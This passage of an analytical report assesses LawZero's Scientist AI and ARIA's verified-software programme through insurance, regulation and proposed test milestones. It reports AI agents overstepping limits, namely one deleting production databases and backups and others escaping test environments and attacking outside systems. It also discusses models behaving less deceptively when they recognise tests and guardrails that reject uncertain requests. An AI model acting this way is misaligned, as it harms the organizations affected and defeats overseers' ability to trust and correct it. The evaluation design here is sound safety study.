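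Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found in August that cyber insurers, by contrast, were generally explaining how existing cover applies to AI rather than excluding it. But this cover can be limited. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production databases and backups in nine seconds, using access it already had. Cyber policies are usually written for losses caused by an intruder, so they may not cover this one. The magazine adds that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

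Low coverage limits also weaken the insurer's reason to encourage a guardrail. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year that an agent causes a $5 million loss, and a guardrail would halve that chance. The expected saving is $25,000 a year. A large guardrail costs roughly 10 cents a check, so this would pay for about 685 checks a day. But if the insurer pays only the first $500,000 of the loss, it saves $2,500 a year, enough for about 68 checks a day. It can't offer a discount that covers the guardrail, so the company has most of the reason to buy one.

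Insurers have little claims history from which to price these risks, and a system that estimates the probability of each harmful action could help. They also worry about many losses occurring together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error. That concern should make a guardrail from a different developer attractive, because it's less likely to fail in the same cases as the agent. But if all 10,000 companies bought the same guardrail, it would miss the same kinds of harmful actions at each of them.

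Companies may soon be able to insure their AI without changing it. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from January 2027 the insurer Cowbell will offer small American businesses a policy covering agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval. Insurers will push buyers towards a safer design only if they charge noticeably more to insure the ordinary one.

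### Governments that want their own AI

Canada and Germany have given the clearest sign of demand so far, and safety was only one of their reasons. In the funding announcement published by PR Newswire (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Scientist AI would strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity and help it build AI safely and "on Canadian terms". Industry minister Mélanie Joly mentioned domestic capacity and good jobs. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the design an alternative to potentially uncontrollable agents, but he also spoke of technological sovereignty.

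If LawZero publishes a safer method, every country benefits, including those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay. But the computing center LawZero plans in Canada and the office it plans in Berlin benefit the countries that paid for them, so countries also have a reason to contribute.

It also makes the support less secure, because an ordinary model can be sovereign too. In 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on two of Anthropic's models for national security reasons, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers. Cohere's chief AI officer said in BetaKit's *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models* that the company then heard from a "huge number" of businesses and many governments outside the US and China. They wanted a supply that Washington couldn't cut off. If Scientist AI takes too long or performs badly, a minister who cares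 mostly about independence can put the money into Cohere instead.

Bengio hopes for a coalition of countries that would promise to develop AI safely, share the benefits and not use it to dominate others. He imagines perhaps ten governments, so that no single one could take control. In an open letter to frontier researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that LawZero has a plan to "secure billions more".

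The idea makes the most sense for middle powers, the influential countries other than the United States and China. Like a company that is behind, they have little market share to lose. They could also pay for safety as a public good, without having to win customers. But Wiblin warned that the coalition might oppress the rest of the world, or that one member might take it over. Bengio's answer is to start with democracies and verify that members keep their promises. Two governments paying for research is a good start, but it falls far short of an agreement among ten governments on who controls a frontier model.

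### What rules could change

Liability has a large effect in the payoff example. Suppose accidents with the ordinary design also cost outsiders 16 points a year, and courts made the developer pay for those losses. A laboratory that switched alone would then save 22 points instead of 6, and the highest tax it could accept would rise from 3 to 11 percent. It would gain from adopting a design with a 10 percent tax even if its rival refused.

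Courts may not reliably give developers a reason to adopt safer designs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the law firm Stewarts says that a developer's insurance may not cover an attack by its agent on somebody else. An uninsured developer has more reason to prevent accidents, but it may pay nothing if nobody can show that it did something wrong.

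The European Union can act before an accident happens. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A one-in-ten chance of paying it would have an expected cost of 0.3 percent of revenue, which wouldn't justify much of a safety tax. Losing access to the European market would cost far more. But the law doesn't require any particular design, so a company can try to comply by improving its existing models.

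OpenAI has changed its own rules too. In November it said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It admits that its new requirements slow releases, so ARIA's proofs or LawZero's theorem could become more valuable, because a developer with better evidence might get through review sooner. But OpenAI's own advisory group and board committee oversee the process, and they can accept a case based on tests and monitoring. The company has also agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models and internal systems, partly to meet a commitment to the White House.

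The laboratories are asking for common rules as well. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a five-part proposal for AI legislation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. One would expect this from companies whose safety tax lies between 3 and 12 percent in the example, since each would accept the tax if its rivals had to accept it too. They may also hope to write rules that suit them.

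Ammann is less hopeful about agreement on ARIA's original design. She writes in her May 2026 thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. A power company, for example, can install verified software without waiting for other countries to agree.

She reached that judgment before the most serious agent incidents of the summer. Since then, the UN Security Council has met to discuss AI agents, and Altman and Amodei gave speeches there that Bengio found very similar to his own. This makes some kind of agreement more plausible than it was in May. But the outside evaluations and safety cases leave each company free to choose its own design, and Bengio wrote in October that he didn't expect enough regulation in time. ARIA's judgment about gatekeepers still looks right.

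### Did the incidents of 2026 change what buyers do?

During 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. The best evidence that customers reacted comes from two surveys described in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026). In July, 75 percent of respondents whose organizations deployed agents either let the agents make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56 percent.

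Some of this large one-month drop may come from differences in who answered. The figure also combines what companies had already done with what they planned, so it doesn't show how many took permissions away from agents. Still, it's more informative than asking only whether people are worried.

Other evidence suggests that buyers kept their agents. ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* quotes an executive who says that "nobody is walking away" from open AI infrastructure and that organizations are just taking the agents that run on it more seriously. He notes that two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for almost $13 billion. In Flashpoint's survey, half the respondents expected larger budgets over the next year and none expected smaller ones.

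The customers who approached Cohere were reacting to the loss of Anthropic's models, not to an agent that had misbehaved. This is only one case, but it suggests that buyers can be quicker to switch developers when their own supply is interrupted than when another company has an accident.

Buyers therefore seem to have become more careful about how much they let agents do, without changing their minds about which kind of AI to buy. Their caution could still help LawZero. If a person who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes reviewing each change, the review costs $5, or 50 times as much as a 10-cent check. A company that currently pays for human review has a strong reason to try a guardrail, provided it trusts the guardrail enough to reassign the reviewer. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

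## What results would show that the bets are working or failing?

LawZero's first products are due in 2027, and Ammann's programme at ARIA finishes at the end of that year, so both should have results by then. But a product demonstration may include only a few well-chosen examples, and a verified system may be too simple to show that the method works on real problems. Anyone who wants to learn from the results should decide beforehand what would count as success.

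### What the two programmes have promised

In April 2026, Bengio described two experiments to 80,000 Hours. One trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary ones, and the other fine-tunes a larger model while tracking its deception. In both, he wants to see more honesty and no loss of capability. He set no deadline, but he spoke of the engineering needed in "the coming year or two" and said the approach wouldn't take a decade.

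Both experiments need tagged data, but the July paper leaves the tagging algorithm unspecified, so a working tagging pipeline is the earliest milestone. Publishing it would let other groups repeat the experiments. LawZero now has more hardware for this work because Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero says will go towards training and evaluating the core components of Scientist AI.

The 2027 date comes from Be Giant, which reports that LawZero plans to "demonstrate" working products, starting with the guardrail. LawZero has not yet decided what it will eventually sell. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that the team saw several possible routes, and that a completely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude was a "maybe".

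ARIA's deliverables are more definite. Ammann defines narrow success as credible demonstrations of AI-assisted verification on systems that matter, and the open-source toolkit that makes them possible. The toolkit should include a common language for describing systems and specifications, a database in which many agents can store and check proofs at once, and interfaces that let a few people supervise many agents. In his current call for proposals, Ammann adds that the verified software should be good enough for production use.

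The table lists what each milestone could show. Bengio and Ammann set no pass marks for these milestones, so all the numerical thresholds are this report's own.

| Milestone | Sense of competing | Would favor supporters | Would favor critics | Would be ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero: data-tagging pipeline (no date) | Replacement, safer agents, guardrail | Outsiders find errors in under 1 percent of records, with no bias towards any subject | Errors in over 5 percent, or clusters of errors on subjects such as AI safety | Few errors, according to LawZero, but the data and code stay private |
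| LawZero: small model trained from scratch (no date) | Replacement, safer agents, guardrail | Capability loss of at most 5 percent that doesn't grow with size, and half as much deception as the best ordinary model | Capability loss above 10 percent and growing, or no gain in honesty over ordinary honesty training | The model is honest but answers close to 50 percent on most questions |
| LawZero: fine-tuned larger model (no date) | Guardrail, safer agents | Deception halves, and capability stays within 2 percent of a model fine-tuned on ordinary text | Deception falls no further than in the model fine-tuned on ordinary text | Deception falls, but the model also gets better at recognizing tests |
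| LawZero: first working products (2027) | Guardrail | An outside company finds that it catches more harmful actions than its existing monitor, with no more false alarms | It catches fewer, or LawZero shows nothing by the end of 2027 | It works on examples that LawZero chose |
| ARIA: verified security-critical systems (end of 2027) | High-assurance niches | Three components of at least 10,000 lines withstand six weeks of attack, and an organization without ARIA funding uses one | Only toy systems pass, or attackers get past the proofs through faulty specifications | Attackers get in by a route that the team had excluded from its assumptions |
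| ARIA: open toolkit (end of 2027) | High-assurance niches | It halves the cost of verification for teams without ARIA funding | AI agents do equally well with existing tools | Only ARIA's own teams use it |

False alarms matter a lot for the guardrail because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 95 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest will stop 95 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones. About ten in every eleven blocks would be mistakes, even though LawZero could accurately report that the guardrail catches 95 percent of harmful actions. A useful demonstration would test the guardrail on a realistic mix of actions and report the percentages of harmful actions caught and harmless actions blocked.

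### A fair comparison

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin compared a rough early Scientist AI to GPT-1, the 2018 ancestor of ChatGPT. He remembered GPT-1 as "complete rubbish", but said it had still drawn a lot of people into the field. Supporters could defend a poor first Scientist AI the same way, but the first model in a dead-end approach would also be poor. The best early way to tell the difference is to check whether the gap with ordinary models narrows as both get larger, which requires testing at least three sizes.

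LawZero could train models with 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text. It can't match one ordinary model on both data and computing power, though, because working with hidden statements makes Scientist AI's training more expensive. If it costs five times as much, each size needs four versions:

| Version | Training text | Cost for all three sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same data | Raw text, read once | $220,000 |
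| Ordinary model, same computing power | Raw text, read five times | $1.1 million |
| Ordinary training on tagged text | Tagged text, read once | $220,000 |
| Scientist AI | Tagged text, with hidden statements | $1.1 million |

Repeating everything from three different random starting points would cost $7.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, and tagging the text with a 7-billion-parameter model would add about $80,000. LawZero might have $65 million for computing over four years, which would cover both.

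The version with ordinary training on tagged text shows how much the tags achieve by themselves. If it were as honest as Scientist AI, frontier companies could adopt the tags and ignore the rest of the design. That would be very good for safety, but it would be evidence against LawZero's claim that the training objective matters.

Ordinary models should also get as much computing power to answer as Scientist AI, which may make several calls to propose and weigh hidden statements. LawZero should also test ordinary models that have had the usual reinforcement learning, because those are the models customers buy.

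The capability test should use new questions that no model has seen in training. For multiple-choice questions, Scientist AI can give a probability for each option and choose the most probable one. But a system can do well on these questions and still be unable to write a program, so the test should also include tasks where each system has to produce the answer itself. For these tasks, Scientist AI's Explainer would propose answers and its Predictor would choose among them.

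**Calibration.** A system is calibrated if the statements it rates at 80 percent turn out to be true 80 percent of the time. A system can easily achieve this without being useful. If half the statements in a test are true, a system that always answers 50 percent is perfectly calibrated.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI might fail in roughly this way on subjects such as psychology, where it will have few verified facts to learn from. He thinks a system that reports its uncertainty is better than an overconfident one, and he expects a guardrail to reject requests when it is uncertain. Whether it does depends on the rule it uses. If a guardrail always estimated a 50 percent probability of harm, a fixed limit on that probability would block almost everything. But the rule in the July paper compares the probability of harm from acting with the probability from doing nothing. Both estimates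 would be 50 percent, so the guardrail would let everything through.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, penalizes both vagueness and overconfidence:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. Suppose a test has two equally sized groups of statements, and 80 percent of the statements are true in one group and 20 percent in the other.

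| Answers for the two groups | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent for both | Yes, over the whole test | 0.25 |
| 90 and 10 percent | No, overconfident | 0.17 |
| 80 and 20 percent | Yes | 0.16 |

The overconfident system does much better than the one that never commits itself, so LawZero shouldn't report calibration alone.

**Deception.** A system that only returns numbers can't write a flattering email. If the test counted lies in free text, Scientist AI would look honest because of its format, so all the models should give probabilities for the same statements. Researchers could then repeat each question and add that the user hopes the answer is yes. A hope usually isn't evidence, so an honest model's probability shouldn't move. (Saying that the user *believes* the answer is yes would be a worse test, because an informed person's belief is some evidence.)

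Scientist AI also has to beat simpler alternatives. Anthropic tested lie detection on models that researchers had trained to lie. Each method's score was the chance that it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement, so guessing would score 0.5. Asking a model whether its own statement was true scored 0.82 on average. Using a model with ordinary honesty fine-tuning as the judge raised this to 0.88, and more complicated methods did worse. If Scientist AI scored 0.89 on the same test, few companies would change how they train their models.

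LawZero's theory also makes a more distinctive prediction, that adding more stories about deceptive AI to the training text should make an ordinary model more deceptive but not Scientist AI. LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on text about undesirable behavior are more likely to behave that way, and argues that tagging prevents this. Researchers could test the prediction by training both kinds of model with four different amounts of these stories, which would cost about $400,000 at the smallest size. If both became equally deceptive, LawZero would be wrong about one of the main benefits of tagging, however well Scientist AI did on other tests.

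### How a 5 percent loss could shrink or grow

Suppose the smallest Scientist AI has 1 billion parameters and scores 5 percent lower on capability than the ordinary model with the same computing power. We could infer very little from this about a model of frontier size. A model with 729 billion parameters is six triplings larger, so its capability loss would be 5 × f⁶ percent, where f is the factor by which each tripling multiplies the loss. The table shows three possible trends.

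| Parameters | Each tripling cuts the loss by a fifth | The loss stays the same | Each tripling raises the loss by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 billion | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 9 billion | 3.2% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 729 billion | 1.3% | 5.0% | 19.1% |

These losses can also be expressed as delays. Suppose an ordinary large model scores 60, and each 3-point gain near that score requires doubling the computing power. A Scientist AI that scores 57 is then 5 percent worse, or one doubling behind. If better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, that is a delay of about eight months. A loss of 1.3 percent would be a delay of about two months, and a loss of 19.1 percent about two and a half years. Wiblin reports that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter. The shrinking loss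 would be good evidence against that view, while the growing one would largely support it.

Small measurement errors can hide whether the loss shrinks or grows with scale. Suppose researchers measure a 5 percent loss at all three sizes, but each figure could be off by half a percentage point. The true loss might be falling from 5.5 to 4.5 percent, which would take it to 3.0 percent at 729 billion parameters, or rising from 4.5 to 5.5 percent, which would take it to 8.2 percent. If each figure could be off by a full percentage point, the range widens to between 1.8 and 13.5 percent. Repeated runs are worth paying for because they reduce this error.

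LawZero could make the result much more convincing by publishing a forecast for a model with 27 billion parameters and then training one. The three trends imply losses of 2.6, 5.0 and 9.8 percent at that size. Training one Scientist AI and one ordinary model with the same computing power would cost about $4.5 million. An accurate forecast would give outside funders some reason to trust the next forecast.

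How much capability loss is acceptable also depends on what competing means. A Scientist AI that was 8 percent less capable but far more honest could still make a good guardrail. To replace frontier models, it would need that loss to be clearly shrinking.

### How good results could mislead

The fine-tuning experiment is cheaper but harder to interpret, because most of the open-weight models that LawZero tried lost points after a little fine-tuning on any data. Suppose a model scores 80 on a public test, 72 after fine-tuning on tagged data, and 73 after the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary text. Only 1 of the 8 points lost is then due to LawZero's method. Each model fine-tuned on tagged data therefore needs to be compared with a copy fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary text. New test questions would also help, since the original 80 may have come partly from practice on the old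 ones.

Retraining doesn't always lower scores. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* describes how the company retrained two open-weight Qwen models and substantially improved them in a wide range of areas. The work took three months and included large-scale data curation and new reward designs, so it doesn't contradict what Bengio said about light fine-tuning. But it sets a higher standard for LawZero, because if three months of ordinary retraining can improve a model, a Scientist AI that only keeps its original score has missed out on that improvement.

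Deception scores can also mislead in the opposite direction, making a method look better than it is. Suppose a model deceives people in 2 percent of the situations it identifies as tests and in 20 percent of all others. If it identifies half of all tests, researchers will measure a deception rate of 11 percent. If further training leaves both rates unchanged but raises the share of tests it identifies to 90 percent, the measured rate will fall to 3.8 percent, which on a graph would look the same as the steady improvement Bengio hopes to see.

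Making the tests more realistic helps, but a model may have other clues that it is being tested. LawZero tested whether models notice disturbances to their internal activity and found that they detected disturbances such as dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. A model that recognizes dropout might infer that it is in training, regardless of what is in the text.

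Researchers should measure how often each model recognizes a test and report this next to its deception rate. They can also compare its behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, where outsiders can check what it did. Test recognition is less of a problem with small models, which are probably worse at it, but their good results may not carry over to larger models that can recognize tests.

### Can an experiment refute the theorem?

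LawZero's theorem is reassuring only if two numbers are small: R, the share of dangerous networks before training, and C, the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues outline a way to test whether R is small. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points and record the levels of loss they reach. Attackers would then search for dangerous Predictors at those levels. If they found many, the claim that R is small would be false.

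Finding dangerous Predictors among *trained* networks would show that C × R is too large, but not which factor is responsible. That distinction hardly matters to anyone deciding whether to use the system.

Confirming the claim through repeated training would take an impractical number of runs. If 50 independent training runs produce no dangerous Predictor, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 6 percent. To show that it is below one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion runs, which would cost over $1,000 trillion at $350,000 each. The paper suggests adapting methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, with training loss in place of energy.

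It is also hard to tell whether a given Predictor is dangerous, because the definition uses the exact Bayesian posterior, which nobody can calculate for the real world. Researchers could calculate it for an artificial world. A world described by 20 true-or-false statements has 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million, and a laptop can go through them one by one. LawZero could train thousands of tiny Predictors on data from such a world and count the dangerous ones.

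The same experiment could test the guardrail, by showing how often individually acceptable actions add up to too much risk.

Good results in a world of 20 statements wouldn't prove much about language models, but bad results would be more informative because LawZero would have to explain why a larger network should do better. LawZero should set the level of added risk that counts as dangerous before the search begins. Otherwise it could raise that level afterwards and reclassify some dangerous Predictors as safe.

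### What would show that ARIA made a difference?

Ammann says that an ARIA programme should create something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". Frontier models are getting so much better at proofs that impressive verified software will probably appear by the end of 2027 even without the programme. ARIA therefore needs a comparison as much as LawZero does. It could have the same AI agents verify the same components, once with its toolkit and once with existing tools such as Lean and Dafny, and compare the total cost. The cost should include the time people spend checking specifications, because that is the work the toolkit most needs to reduce.

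The size of the verified software also matters. Ammann describes a scale from toy examples and isolated results, through components and whole systems, to software that stays verified as its owners change it. Five people working through one of ARIA's eight-week sprints would put in about 0.8 person-years. If they verified a component as large and difficult as seL4, which took 13 person-years, they would cut the labor about 17-fold. The component would have to be new, because the agents may have learned seL4's published proof in training.

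Even that might not be enough for Ammann's larger aim of closing the gap between how fast AI writes software and how fast people can verify it. The gap won't shrink if writing speeds up as fast as verification does. She cites Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

ARIA's strongest evidence should come from its red team, the attackers who try to break each system. But ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through its current call. Even if the red team tried ten systems and broke none, up to 26 percent of similar systems could still be breakable with the same effort, at 95 percent confidence. The red team should also attack ordinary versions of the same software, as the hackers in the HACMS project did. If it can't break those either, the test was too easy to pass.

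The implications of a successful attack depend on its cause. A flaw in the proof checker would count heavily against the whole approach. A faulty specification would support the critics' view that the proofs were never the hard part. A stolen password might not count against the proofs, unless the team had claimed to protect against password theft. ARIA requires teams to state their threat models and assumptions clearly, which should leave less room for dispute afterwards.

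### Did ARIA update honestly or move the goal?

ARIA seems to have been honest about changing its plan. It announced the change while the programme was still running, named the hypothesis that had turned out false, and kept the end date. Ammann's programme page still lists the old calls for proposals, marked as canceled or repurposed, so anyone can compare the two plans.

But ARIA did replace its original goal with an easier one. Producing verified security software won't show that ARIA could have built agreement on gatekeepers, and HACMS had already shown that such software could withstand skilled attackers. A fair assessment would record that ARIA abandoned the original bet without testing whether a gatekeeper would work, and would judge the new bet separately.

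Ammann also plans to keep adjusting what counts as ambitious while AI improves. This is reasonable if it means raising the standard, since a result that seemed remarkable in May 2026 may be routine by late 2027. It becomes a problem if ARIA chooses the standard after seeing the results. She also says the most important applications will probably come from other people after the programme ends. That may be true, but nobody can check it in 2027. A fair test would be to count, in 2029, the systems that rely on the toolkit and never received ARIA money.

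LawZero has even more room to redefine success, since its plan now includes agents and the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues did not. If companies' models became so safe that nobody needed LawZero's, LawZero's mission would have succeeded even though its bet on a different design had failed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can be sure the companies' own methods will fail.

He also argued that, with so much at stake, it would be irrational not to try Scientist AI even without a guarantee that it works. This is a good argument for an $8 million experiment, but it would be much weaker as a case for spending billions if that experiment went badly.

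A public wager would make it harder for either side to change the terms later. Ammann calls her programme "a set of bets about a moving target", but she doesn't give odds for any of them in her thesis. She and a skeptic could bet on whether, by 31 December 2027, three newly verified components of at least 10,000 lines each have withstood six weeks of attack and an organization outside the programme is using at least one of them. An independent judge would decide whether any successful attack fell within the stated assumptions. If she put the chance at 70 percent and the skeptic at 30, each would expect to gain £40 from an even £100 bet.
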